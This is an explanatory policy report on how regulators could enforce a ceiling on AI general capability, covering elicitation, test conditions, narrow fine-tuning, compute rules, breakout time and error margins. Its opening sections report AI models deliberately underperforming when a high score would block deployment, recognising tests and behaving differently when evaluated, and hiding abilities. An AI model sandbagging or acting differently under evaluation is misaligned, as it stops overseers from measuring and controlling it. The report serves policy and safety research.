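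In all these experiments, researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform, mostly on questions with clear answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that the full ability of a model that underperforms without such training or instruction might be harder to elicit. The model could do well on tasks that resemble the ones used in training and badly on others. In their game, training on one task did not improve performance on another task where a model was selectively underperforming, so inspectors would have to repeat the training for each kind of ability under the cap.

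### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models hundreds of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

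Those models were asked directly whether they were being tested, and may notice less often when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time in safety tests. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

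It is less clear that recognising a test changes a model's results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. In other experiments it cites, changing a model's internal representation of being tested shifted safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. Recognition can also raise a score. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking and got around it using the reasoning skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

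Most of this evidence concerns how models behave and is of little use for judging whether they hide general ability. But researchers have caught models doing badly on purpose when a high score would prevent deployment, and a freeze would create that situation. Small effects in today's tests are therefore only limited reassurance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. An inspector enforcing a cap could hardly decline, and would have to approve or forbid the model.

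The same paper describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Like fine-tuning, this requires access to the weights, so it could not be done through a company's ordinary customer interface.

### Developers who test badly

A developer close to the limit can lower its model's score through weak elicitation, meaning it tests the model badly, without altering the model to hide its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a company that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Weak elicitation is harder to prove than Volkswagen's fraud because it leaves no evidence in the model's weights.

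Suppose a freeze set a limit of 8 hours on AISI's hacking horizon. The best models would stay under the limit if tested with 2.5 million tokens per task, which gives a horizon of about 2 hours, but exceed it with 50 million, which gives about 14 hours. The developer could defend the smaller budget as standard practice. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI itself used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and said that without it models would succeed so often that it couldn't estimate their horizons reliably.

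The rule therefore has to specify the test conditions and require someone other than the developer to make the final measurement. Even conditions that seem minor can change scores a lot. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they weren't.

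| Condition | What the rule could require |
|---|---|
| Tools and agent software | The best available software, with new tests when it improves substantially |
| Tokens per task | Several budgets, rising until scores level off or reach a stated maximum |
| Number of attempts | A fixed number, with a success if any attempt is right |
| Feedback on answers | Allowed where users would have it too, as with code and formal proofs |
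| Extra training | A fixed number of solved examples for each kind of task |
| Who runs the tests | An independent team with access to the weights and help from the developer |

Inspectors should test the anchor model, the strongest one permitted, under the same conditions as any new model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, which would reveal a new model that performs as well as the old one on short runs but far better on long ones. Testing the anchor under the same conditions also prevents better agent software from making it illegal, because the limit would rise with the anchor's score.

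The inspectors must also know that they are testing the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. This hardware could show that the weights under test match the weights in use, but according to the paper, existing chips probably could not withstand tampering by a state.

### Capping the model or the whole system

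A cap can apply to the weights, tested under stated conditions, or to the whole system of weights, tools and computing time. A cap on the weights is easier to enforce, because only a few companies train frontier models and each model needs approval before release. But people will keep getting more out of an approved model as agent software improves and computing gets cheaper.

The EU's AI Act takes the first approach. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that its rules for general-purpose AI cover "models" and not "systems". He thinks this was reasonable when legislators drafted the law but is a weakness now that systems and agents may become the main source of risk, although the accompanying code of practice is meant to address this.

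A cap on the system would follow real capability more closely, but every new tool or longer time limit would create a new system to test. Davidson and colleagues warned that many more people can build agent software than can train a frontier model. To enforce the cap, governments would have to watch every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights inside secured data centres and monitoring the centres closely. That can't work for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

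A limit on computing speed, in FLOP/s, might seem to get around this. President Biden's AI order, since revoked, set thresholds for training and also covered data centres with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a treaty can define its compute threshold as either a total or a speed. Of the eight proposals they compare, only the MIRI draft and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* restrict how fast a chip can calculate or which number formats it can use.

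Only strict speed limits could restrict the number of copies of a model that run at once, which capability scores don't measure. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a data centre operating at a full 10^20 FLOP/s could run about 14 million copies, each processing 50 tokens a second.

A speed limit does almost nothing to prevent long runs. Processing 50 million tokens with the same model takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in roughly four hours at half its rated speed. To stop a user from giving a model that much time, a government would have to control individual chips.

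## Whether narrow training leaves general capability unchanged

Better tools can raise a model's score without changing its weights. Further training changes the weights themselves, and a freeze with room for narrow work has to permit it when it improves only one skill. Let G be a model's general score and N its score in the domain the developer wants to improve, with 0 marking the score before training and 1 the score after. The condition for permitting the training is

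G₁ ≤ G₀ + τ

where τ is a small tolerance. N₁ can be as high as the developer likes. G may also fall, since a freeze has no reason to forbid a model for getting worse.

The tests behind G, like those behind a capability index, have to leave out the developer's chosen domain. The condition matters only for models near the ceiling, because a developer whose model is well below the ceiling can make general improvements until the model reaches it.

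### Two copies with the same gain

Suppose developers train two copies of a permitted model on formal proofs. The tolerance is 2 points, and G is the average of four other tests:

| | Proofs (N) | Programming | Planning | Medicine | Law | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Copy A | 70 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Copy B | 70 | 58 | 57 | 52 | 53 | 55 |

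Both copies gain 30 points on proofs, so a customer who uses them only for proofs couldn't tell them apart. Only copy A is legal. If G had included proofs, it would have risen by 6 points for A and 10 for B, and inspectors would have rejected both.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 28% to 50% with supervised fine-tuning and to 54% with reinforcement learning. On eight tests of other skills, the average fell from 38% to 33% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 52% with reinforcement learning.

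That 14-point rise overstates the gain in ability. Huan and colleagues measured the starting model at 11% on ACPBench, a test of planning, and at above 65% after either kind of training. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same starting model at 54% in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Like other models fresh from pretraining, it may not have answered in the format the test expects, which almost any further training can fix. Without ACPBench, the average gain from reinforcement learning falls to 8 points. Inspectors therefore need to bring out the starting model's full ability before they record G₀, or harmless training will look like a general improvement.

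### What training in mathematics does to other skills

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that can already follow instructions. They used 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and 40,000 worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Qwen on 5,000 coding problems in addition to the mathematics.

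The table averages the changes in their scores, in percentage points. It leaves out two tests of refusing harmful requests, which don't measure capability. It separately shows CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, because its scores changed so much.

| Model and training | Four mathematics tests | Eleven other tests | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning on mathematics | +12 | +2 | +42 |
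| Qwen, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | +19 | +4 | +49 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | +26 | −13 | −10 |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning on mathematics | +2 | −1 | +26 |
| Gemma, supervised fine-tuning | +2 | −24 | −51 |

If inspectors left out CoQA and averaged the rest, reinforcement learning on mathematics would just about pass with a tolerance of 2 points. But that average combines large gains and losses. Qwen gained 12 points in planning and 14 in common-sense questions about time, but lost 8 in using tools and 7 in following precise instructions. Its scores rose by more than 3 points on six of the 12 tests, including CoQA, while Gemma's did so on only three. A regulator who counts the domains that improved would be more worried about the Qwen model than one who looks at the average.

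The CoQA result may only show that the models learned to answer more directly, because CoQA scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference answer. Training on contest mathematics probably doesn't teach a model to read better.

The two studies also disagree about individual tests. For the same Qwen model, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the instruction-following score from 69% to 70%, while Cheng and colleagues found that it fell from 66% to 60%. On a test of spotting made-up statements, one study found a gain of 5 points and the other a loss of 7. The training runs weren't identical, since Huan's model reached 56% on a 2024 mathematics contest and Cheng's only 33%. Still, an inspector can't look up in a published study how much a given kind of training will change other abilities, so someone has to test each model.

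Supervised fine-tuning usually lowers a model's other scores, which makes it look safer for a freeze, but those losses may not last. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0 on two of the tests, which suggests that they had stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost all the relevant abilities. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring them back. If so, a developer could train a model on mathematics, pass inspection with a low G, and then restore the model's other abilities. Inspectors would need to try restoring those abilities before measuring G, with the same fine-tuning they would use on a model that hides its abilities.

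### Why some of the gain spreads

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple mathematical model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In this model, training on mathematics makes the AI more likely to pick the strategies that worked there on any task it treats as similar.

Suppose that on a new task, a model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and an educated guess 20%. In the extreme case, training on mathematics removes guessing and leaves the ratio of algebra to search unchanged. The model then uses search 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5% of the time. It gets better at tasks that need search without learning anything new, and it fails every task that needs a guess.

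Some of the measurements fit this explanation. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's success rate on programming contest problems rose from 20% to 26% with one attempt per problem. With 1,024 attempts, it solved about 64% of the problems, compared with 63% before training. The training seems to have made the model try good approaches sooner. An inspector would therefore find a general gain of 6 percentage points if the test allowed one attempt per problem, but almost no gain if it allowed a thousand.

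But this explanation doesn't account for every result. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained model almost never solved, success with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also compared strategies on 240 questions. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or the untrained model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

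All this evidence comes from fairly small models and short training runs on problems with a final answer. Nobody in these studies trained a frontier model on formal proofs for months, so the results don't establish whether the effects of such training would stay narrow or spread to other capabilities.

### Which safety skills are separable

Most proposed exemptions are for work that makes AI safer, so it matters whether safety skills can improve without general capability also improving. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models, and treated it as each model's capability score. This sum captured 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark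 matched their ranking on capability.

For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher score on each benchmark means a safer model:

| Safety property | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Hard reading questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
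| Recognising what most people find morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Hard science questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.78 |
| Giving answers that a judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy (calibration) | 0.20 |
| Avoiding biased answers, three tests | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), three tests | −0.43 to −0.28 |
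| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking, three tests | −0.88 to −0.81 |

In Ren and colleagues' study, calibration, low bias and resistance to jailbreaks looked separable from general capability, but the skills needed to supervise stronger AI did not. This is awkward because checking other models' work is one of the most useful things a safety researcher could ask a model to do. The study didn't cover tools for seeing what happens inside a model, since that field had no established benchmarks.

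The result can depend on the choice of metric. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between confidence and accuracy, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. With the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, the correlation was 0.96, because that score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A freeze that exempted "better calibration" and measured it by the Brier score would exempt nearly any general improvement.

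These correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show how training changes a single model. Models that score well on ethics questions also tend to be more capable, but a developer might be able to train a model on those questions without making it more capable. For a freeze, a high correlation is only a reason to test more carefully.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy on this task correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models, so stopping there would have led to the opposite conclusion about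 that skill.

There may also be no single "safety" domain to exempt. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused *Safetywashing*'s data and found that, apart from the three jailbreak benchmarks, many of the benchmarks that seemed separable from capability barely correlated with each other. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested how models behave under pressure and found instead that behaviours such as honesty and resistance to manipulation tend to correlate. It also cites a finding that honesty doesn't correlate with general capability, which would make honesty training a good candidate for an exemption.

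An exemption could also make models less safe while G stays level, and a limit on general capability would not catch this. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that training it to be safe again reduced its reasoning ability. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that Qwen's accuracy on one test of refusing harmful requests fell from 74% to 66% after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

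### Holding one domain down

Among ordinary models, knowledge useful for biological weapons rises with general capability about as reliably as anything Ren and colleagues measured. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that developers can break this link. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the last one.

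The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 MMLU subjects outside the filtered areas, and on tests of common sense and reading. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they did no better than chance when given each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when given all the answers at once, perhaps because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests.

Filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the models still resisted learning it better than any that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. Password-locked models, by contrast, often recovered their abilities after very little fine-tuning. An inspector can rely much more on a model that never learned something than on one that developers have trained not to reveal it.

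However, the filtered models could use the dangerous knowledge when it appeared in their input, for example in a search result. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with a relevant text.

*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that general scores can stay level when a model lacks one body of knowledge. A narrow exemption needs a gain in one domain with no gain elsewhere, which the experiment doesn't test. Filtering may also work better for biology than for general skills. Facts about viruses are mostly in documents that a filter can recognise, whereas examples of planning and argument appear throughout the training data.

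### Compute limits on modified models

The MIRI draft agreement would allow further training of models that predate it, including those above its limit for new models, but would cap each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP. Under that cap, a 70-billion-parameter model could train on about 240 billion more tokens.

The post-training cap allows far more compute than Cheng and colleagues used. Their reinforcement learning produced about 1.6 million answers of at most 16,384 tokens each. At two operations per weight to generate each token and six to train on it, a 14-billion-parameter model would need at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 3% of the cap and below the level at which inspectors would monitor a run. Yet the training raised Qwen's planning score by 12 points. The cap may prevent a very large improvement, but it applies equally to narrow and broad training.

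The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It offers carve-outs for work that needs more compute. The authority's executive council could grant them by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out could allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP or give a smaller run a presumption of approval. The authority's director-general would have to deem the activity safe, but the text doesn't require anyone to measure general capability. "Medical technology" could mean a program that reads X-rays or a general model that advises doctors on anything they ask.

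Under the European Commission's guidelines, training compute determines when a modified model counts as new. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The duties cover only the modification, so the company has to document its changes and new training data but not the whole model.

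A relative limit like this would suit a freeze poorly, because it allows the most extra training on the largest models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so another company could add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17 times the MIRI cap, before reaching the EU threshold. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, the allowance would be more than 300 times the MIRI cap.

The EU rule also has a gap that would matter much more under a freeze. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the one-third test applies only to companies other than the original developer. When the original developer trains its model further, the result counts as the same model, however much it has changed. That developer usually has the most compute and knows the model best. In the EU, it already has a provider's duties, so counting the model as new would change little.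 Under a freeze, the same rule would let the leading companies improve their approved models indefinitely.

### Judging a model by its changed behaviour

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published a collection of outside studies in October 2025 that includes an alternative. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), evaluators would measure a model's level in four broad cognitive abilities before and after a modification. They would then add up the differences, ignoring their signs:

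d = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If d exceeded some limit, the modified model would count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the limit to policymakers. They prefer broad abilities to individual test questions because they want to detect wide changes in behaviour rather than improvement at a few specific tasks. The Commission has not adopted their proposal.

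This is much closer to what a freeze needs, but the formula would have to change. Suppose a model starts at level 5 in all four abilities:

| After training | d | What a freeze should do |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | Permit, if the developer declared the first ability |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | Forbid |
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | Permit |

All three are the same distance from the original, but only the second has become more capable in every area. A freeze should add up only the increases outside the declared domain, which makes the proposal a version of the condition on G.

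Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a way to compare two models question by question. It measures how often they choose the same answers and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the questions and would agree on 60% by chance, their similarity is 0.5. Measuring similarity can reveal that a developer has altered a model even if its average score is the same. But it doesn't show which version is stronger, so it would be more useful for checking that an approved model is still the one in use.

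| Rule | What counts | Limit | Covers the original developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Compute in each post-training run | 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| EU guidelines | Compute as a share of the original's | One third | No |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Change in broad abilities | Not set | Yes |

A regulator could use both a compute limit, which can be applied before training starts, and a behavioural test, which catches training whose effects spread more than expected. Pacchiardi and colleagues would like easily measured quantities such as compute to predict changes in behaviour, but they know of no method that can guarantee in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt there will be one soon.

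### Many small fine-tunes

The simplest way around a limit on each training run is to train in instalments. Twelve monthly runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be legal under the MIRI cap as worded, but would together use about eleven times the compute allowed for a single run. The EU rule has a similar weakness. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications count together towards the one-third limit.

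Small gains can add up unnoticed in a capability test, as they can in tests of uplift. With a tolerance of 2 points per version, twelve versions could raise G by 24 points without breaking the rule. Inspectors can catch this through cumulative accounting, which means comparing every version with the original permitted model and adding up all the compute developers have used on it since.

That requires working copies of the original models and a registry of which model each new one came from. The registry would be hardest to maintain for downloadable models, which thousands of people modify and pass on. Distillation would also break the record of descent, since a student model has new weights even when it learned everything from a registered teacher.

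The tolerance would also restrict honest developers. A company that updates its legal assistant every month might use up the whole tolerance in a year through small gains in general ability that are a side effect of the training. After that, it could release another update only if it first removed some general ability or found a training method that added none. A larger tolerance would help the company, but it would also give everyone else more room for general gains.

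### Specialists behind one interface

A company could also build ten specialist models, each legal under the freeze, and put them behind a single chat window, with a small program that sends each question to the right one. Suppose each specialist scores 80% in its own domain and 40% in the other nine. Each then averages 44% across the ten domains, which is below a ceiling of 50%, but the combined system averages 80% if the program always chooses correctly.

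Each specialist model would pass inspection, and none of the compute limits would apply to the combination, because joining the models needs no training. The proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues wouldn't cover the combination either, because they treat software that coordinates several models as a change to the system, not to a model.

Inspectors would have to test the joined system as if it were one model. This is easy when one company sells the whole package, but much harder when ten companies sell one specialist each and the customer joins them. With 20 specialists on the market, there are more than a million possible combinations. Instead of testing them all, inspectors could join all 20 under the direction of the best permitted general model, which would give a rough idea of what a well-equipped customer could do.

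If a system that combines exempt specialist models exceeds the ceiling, it isn't obvious whom a regulator should stop. Refusing to exempt the newest model would punish its developer for what other companies had already released. Limiting the number of exempt domains in advance would be more predictable, but it would exclude useful work that nobody had thought of yet. A regulator could instead forbid companies to sell the combination and accept that some customers will build it themselves.

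A set of specialist models is not quite a general model, because a problem that mixes law, medicine and programming may not divide neatly between them. How much this matters depends on the model that coordinates the work, so the test should include problems that need several specialists at once. Inspectors who ask only single-domain questions could overestimate the system.

### A broad model with a narrow label

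A developer could call a model narrow when it isn't, and would be most tempted to do so in domains with vague boundaries. For example, a "software engineering" model has to read instructions, plan a project, find information and explain its choices, so a developer could present almost any general training as training for software. An exemption for AI research would be worse, because a model specialized in AI research could help build stronger successors.

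The developer should therefore declare before training which tests belong to the model's domain, and inspectors should run all the others. They should also give the model a search tool, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts they hadn't learned once those facts appeared in a text they were reading. In a field with no established test, inspectors could write one and set the limit at the score of the strongest permitted general model.

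Testing outside the declared domain is expensive, because a model that improves at one thing needs nearly the full set of general tests, including the work of eliciting its best performance. It would also penalize honest developers. A team that trained a model only on mathematics, and then found that it had gained 12 points in planning, could lose the whole training run. Testing saved copies during training would let the team stop sooner, but the model might not yet be good enough at mathematics to be useful.

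## Setting the level, the error margin and the order of tests

Even with an exemption for narrow training, legislators must still choose the ceiling on general capability. They must also decide how close to the ceiling a measured score may come, since every test has some error, and which tests inspectors should run first. The ceiling is the most political of these choices because it determines which existing models stay legal.

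### Where to put the ceiling

A ceiling at the level of today's best model is the easiest to test, because inspectors can run that model beside each new one. It also doesn't require anyone to withdraw a product. But this choice assumes that today's best models are safe to keep and that nobody could develop something dangerous from them before others noticed.

MIRI would set the limit for new models well below the frontier, because nobody can reliably predict where dangerous abilities begin. A limit that is slightly too high could also cost far more to enforce than one that is slightly too low. Barnett describes a regime, based on MIRI's draft, in which governments gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. People could keep running existing models, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. If somebody built a catastrophically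 dangerous model, governments would also have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips ran only approved models, even in small clusters.

Even under a low ceiling on new training, a violator could start from the stronger models that people are allowed to keep. The time a violator would need to get from the strongest available model to a dangerous one is called breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. A regulator could decide how much warning it needs and set the ceiling accordingly.

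### Working backwards from breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. A proposal from September 2026, written ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would apply the same design to AI. It counts a model as dangerous if the model could fully automate its own improvement or help somebody carry out a biological attack, for example with a novel virus. The permitted level should be at least two to three years short of that. The author wants slow-moving institutions to have at least one year to react, and would aim for three years in case the real margin turns out to be only one, since aiming for one might leave only four months.

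The warning time shrinks faster than the gap in capability, because stronger models speed up work on their successors. Suppose the dangerous level is 40 index points above the permitted one, and a violator gains 15 points a year over the first half of the gap and 30 a year over the second. The first half takes 16 months and the second takes 8, so the warning time is two years. Raising the permitted level by 20 points would halve the gap but cut the warning time by two thirds.

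Limits on chips also lengthen breakout time, so a regulator that sets a stricter chip limit can allow a higher capability ceiling. For example, by the proposal's guess, a pause that permits GPT-6 and some maximum number of chips might give about as much warning as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

By the proposal's own estimates, its target is very hard to reach. It estimates that full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best downloadable models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Even if governments destroyed every closed model, a violator who started from a downloadable one and moved at the industry's pace would need only 18 to 32 months to reach full self-improvement. Chip controls would have to provide the rest of the delay. The proposal also calls for destroying at least GPT-6 and Mythos and Fable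 5.1, although it would be difficult to prove that no copies remain.

The most serious weakness of breakout time is that it is a forecast, which inspectors can't check by testing the permitted model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work in February 2029 if it improves slowly at judging whether research results have real value, or in June 2027 if it improves at the faster rate that other forecasters assume. Those dates are 27 and 7 months after the post appeared in November 2026. Changing this one assumption moves the estimate from within the proposal's target range to well below the one-year minimum.

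How quickly developers have caught up in the past is also a poor guide to how quickly a violator would advance. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy or learn from them. A violator trying to pass today's frontier would probably move more slowly because it would have nobody to learn from. If the ceiling were below the frontier, a violator could use methods that others had already used to get past that level.

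The warning time can also shrink even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the same secret advance in capability takes less time. Suppose the advance would take 12 months on the chips one side could divert at the start. If the stock of chips grows by half each year and that side can always divert the same share, the advance takes less than four months after three years and about seven weeks after five. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

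Breakout time is probably the right thing to consider when choosing a ceiling, but it would make a bad legal standard. Regulators could use it to set a fixed index score and a chip limit, both of which inspectors can check, and re-estimate breakout time every year.

### How much margin to leave

Suppose the ceiling is 180 on an illustrative index, where the best models gain 15 points a year. Each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, so about 95% of measured scores fall within 4 points of a model's true capability. A margin of two standard errors is therefore 4 points, and

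4 / 15 × 12 months ≈ 3.2 months of progress.

The margin can go on either side of the ceiling. If the developer must show that its model is legal, the pass mark is 176. If the inspector must show that the model is illegal, the pass mark is 184. A model fails when its measured score is above the pass mark:

chance of failing = Φ((C − P) / 2)

C is the model's true capability, P is the pass mark and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The table gives the chance of failing for two legal models and two illegal ones:

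| True capability | Pass mark 176 | Pass mark 180 | Pass mark 184 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 (legal) | 16% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 178 (legal) | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 182 (illegal) | 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| 186 (illegal) | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 84% |

A false alarm occurs when a legal model fails, and a missed violation occurs when an illegal model passes. Moving the pass mark reduces one error only by increasing the other. With the pass mark at 176, inspectors almost never miss a model at 182, but they reject most models at 178. If the mark is raised to 184, they almost never reject a model at 178, but they miss most models at 182.

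With a pass mark of 176, a developer who wanted a 98% chance of passing would have to stop at 172. That is 8 points below the ceiling, or more than six months of progress, because the regulator and the developer each leave a 4-point margin. If the ceiling is the score of today's best model, that model would fail 98% of the time, so the law would have to exempt it by name.

False alarms can outnumber real violations even when the test is fairly good. Suppose developers submit 95 models at 178 and 5 at 182, and the pass mark is 180. On average, inspectors flag about 15 legal models and 4.2 illegal ones. If they retest the flagged models, with independent errors, and reject only those that fail again, they wrongly reject about 2.4 legal models instead of 15, but they catch only about 3.5 illegal ones instead of 4.2.

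A company can recover from a false alarm if inspectors retest its model promptly, but if an illegal model passes and its weights leak, nobody can recall them. This favours a strict pass mark, with any model that fails locked away until its retest.

Averaging four tests would halve the standard error and reduce the margin to about seven weeks of progress, but only if the tests' errors are independent. Tests that share faulty questions or weak agent software will all be wrong in the same direction. Developers could also exploit random error. A model whose true level is 184 has only a 2.3% chance of scoring under a pass mark of 180, but if its developer submits 30 slightly different versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 50%. Inspectors should average the results for near-identical models instead of accepting the lowest score.

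An error of 2 points is also optimistic for some measures. METR's intervals for time horizons usually span seven months of progress or more, so a ceiling set in hours would need a wider margin.

### Which tests come first

No single measure is available early, covers general capability and is hard to game, but regulators can use several in sequence. They would start with the measures that take the least effort, to find the models worth examining, and base their decision on the more demanding ones.

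| When | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute | Inspectors examine every run above a low line |
| During training | Pretraining loss on several kinds of text | Inspectors pause a run that reaches a warning level |
| After post-training | Broad benchmark index and time horizons | A model above the ceiling is illegal |
| Before any use, including inside the company | Dangerous-capability tests | A model that fails is illegal whatever its general score |

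The compute line should be low because later tests can clear a model that was flagged by mistake but can't catch one that was never examined. If the compute line picks up 90% of the models that exceed the ceiling and later tests catch 95% of those, the whole rule catches about 86%. If the line picks up 99%, the rule catches about 94%. Some models need to be examined however little compute they take, especially those distilled from a frontier model or trained further from a model near the ceiling. Inspectors can find these only through a registry of models' origins.

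Loss should only count against a model, because it gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. But each extra test that can forbid a model adds false alarms, as extra domain caps do.

A protein model might need examination because of its compute, but it couldn't take the general tests and would be legal unless it could design something dangerous. A permitted general model with months of extra training on formal proofs would probably use too little compute to trigger an examination, so its registry entry would have to trigger one instead. Its scores outside mathematics would then determine whether it was still legal.

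Several existing proposals contain parts of this sequence, but none puts a fixed ceiling on general capability. The EU uses compute to presume that a model is highly capable and then considers other evidence. The MIRI draft combines a compute ban with monitoring of smaller runs. Kaplan's counterproposal to OpenAI uses loss as an early warning, followed by an index and tests of whether models can evade monitors. Anthropic's June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, which resembles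 the veto in the last row.

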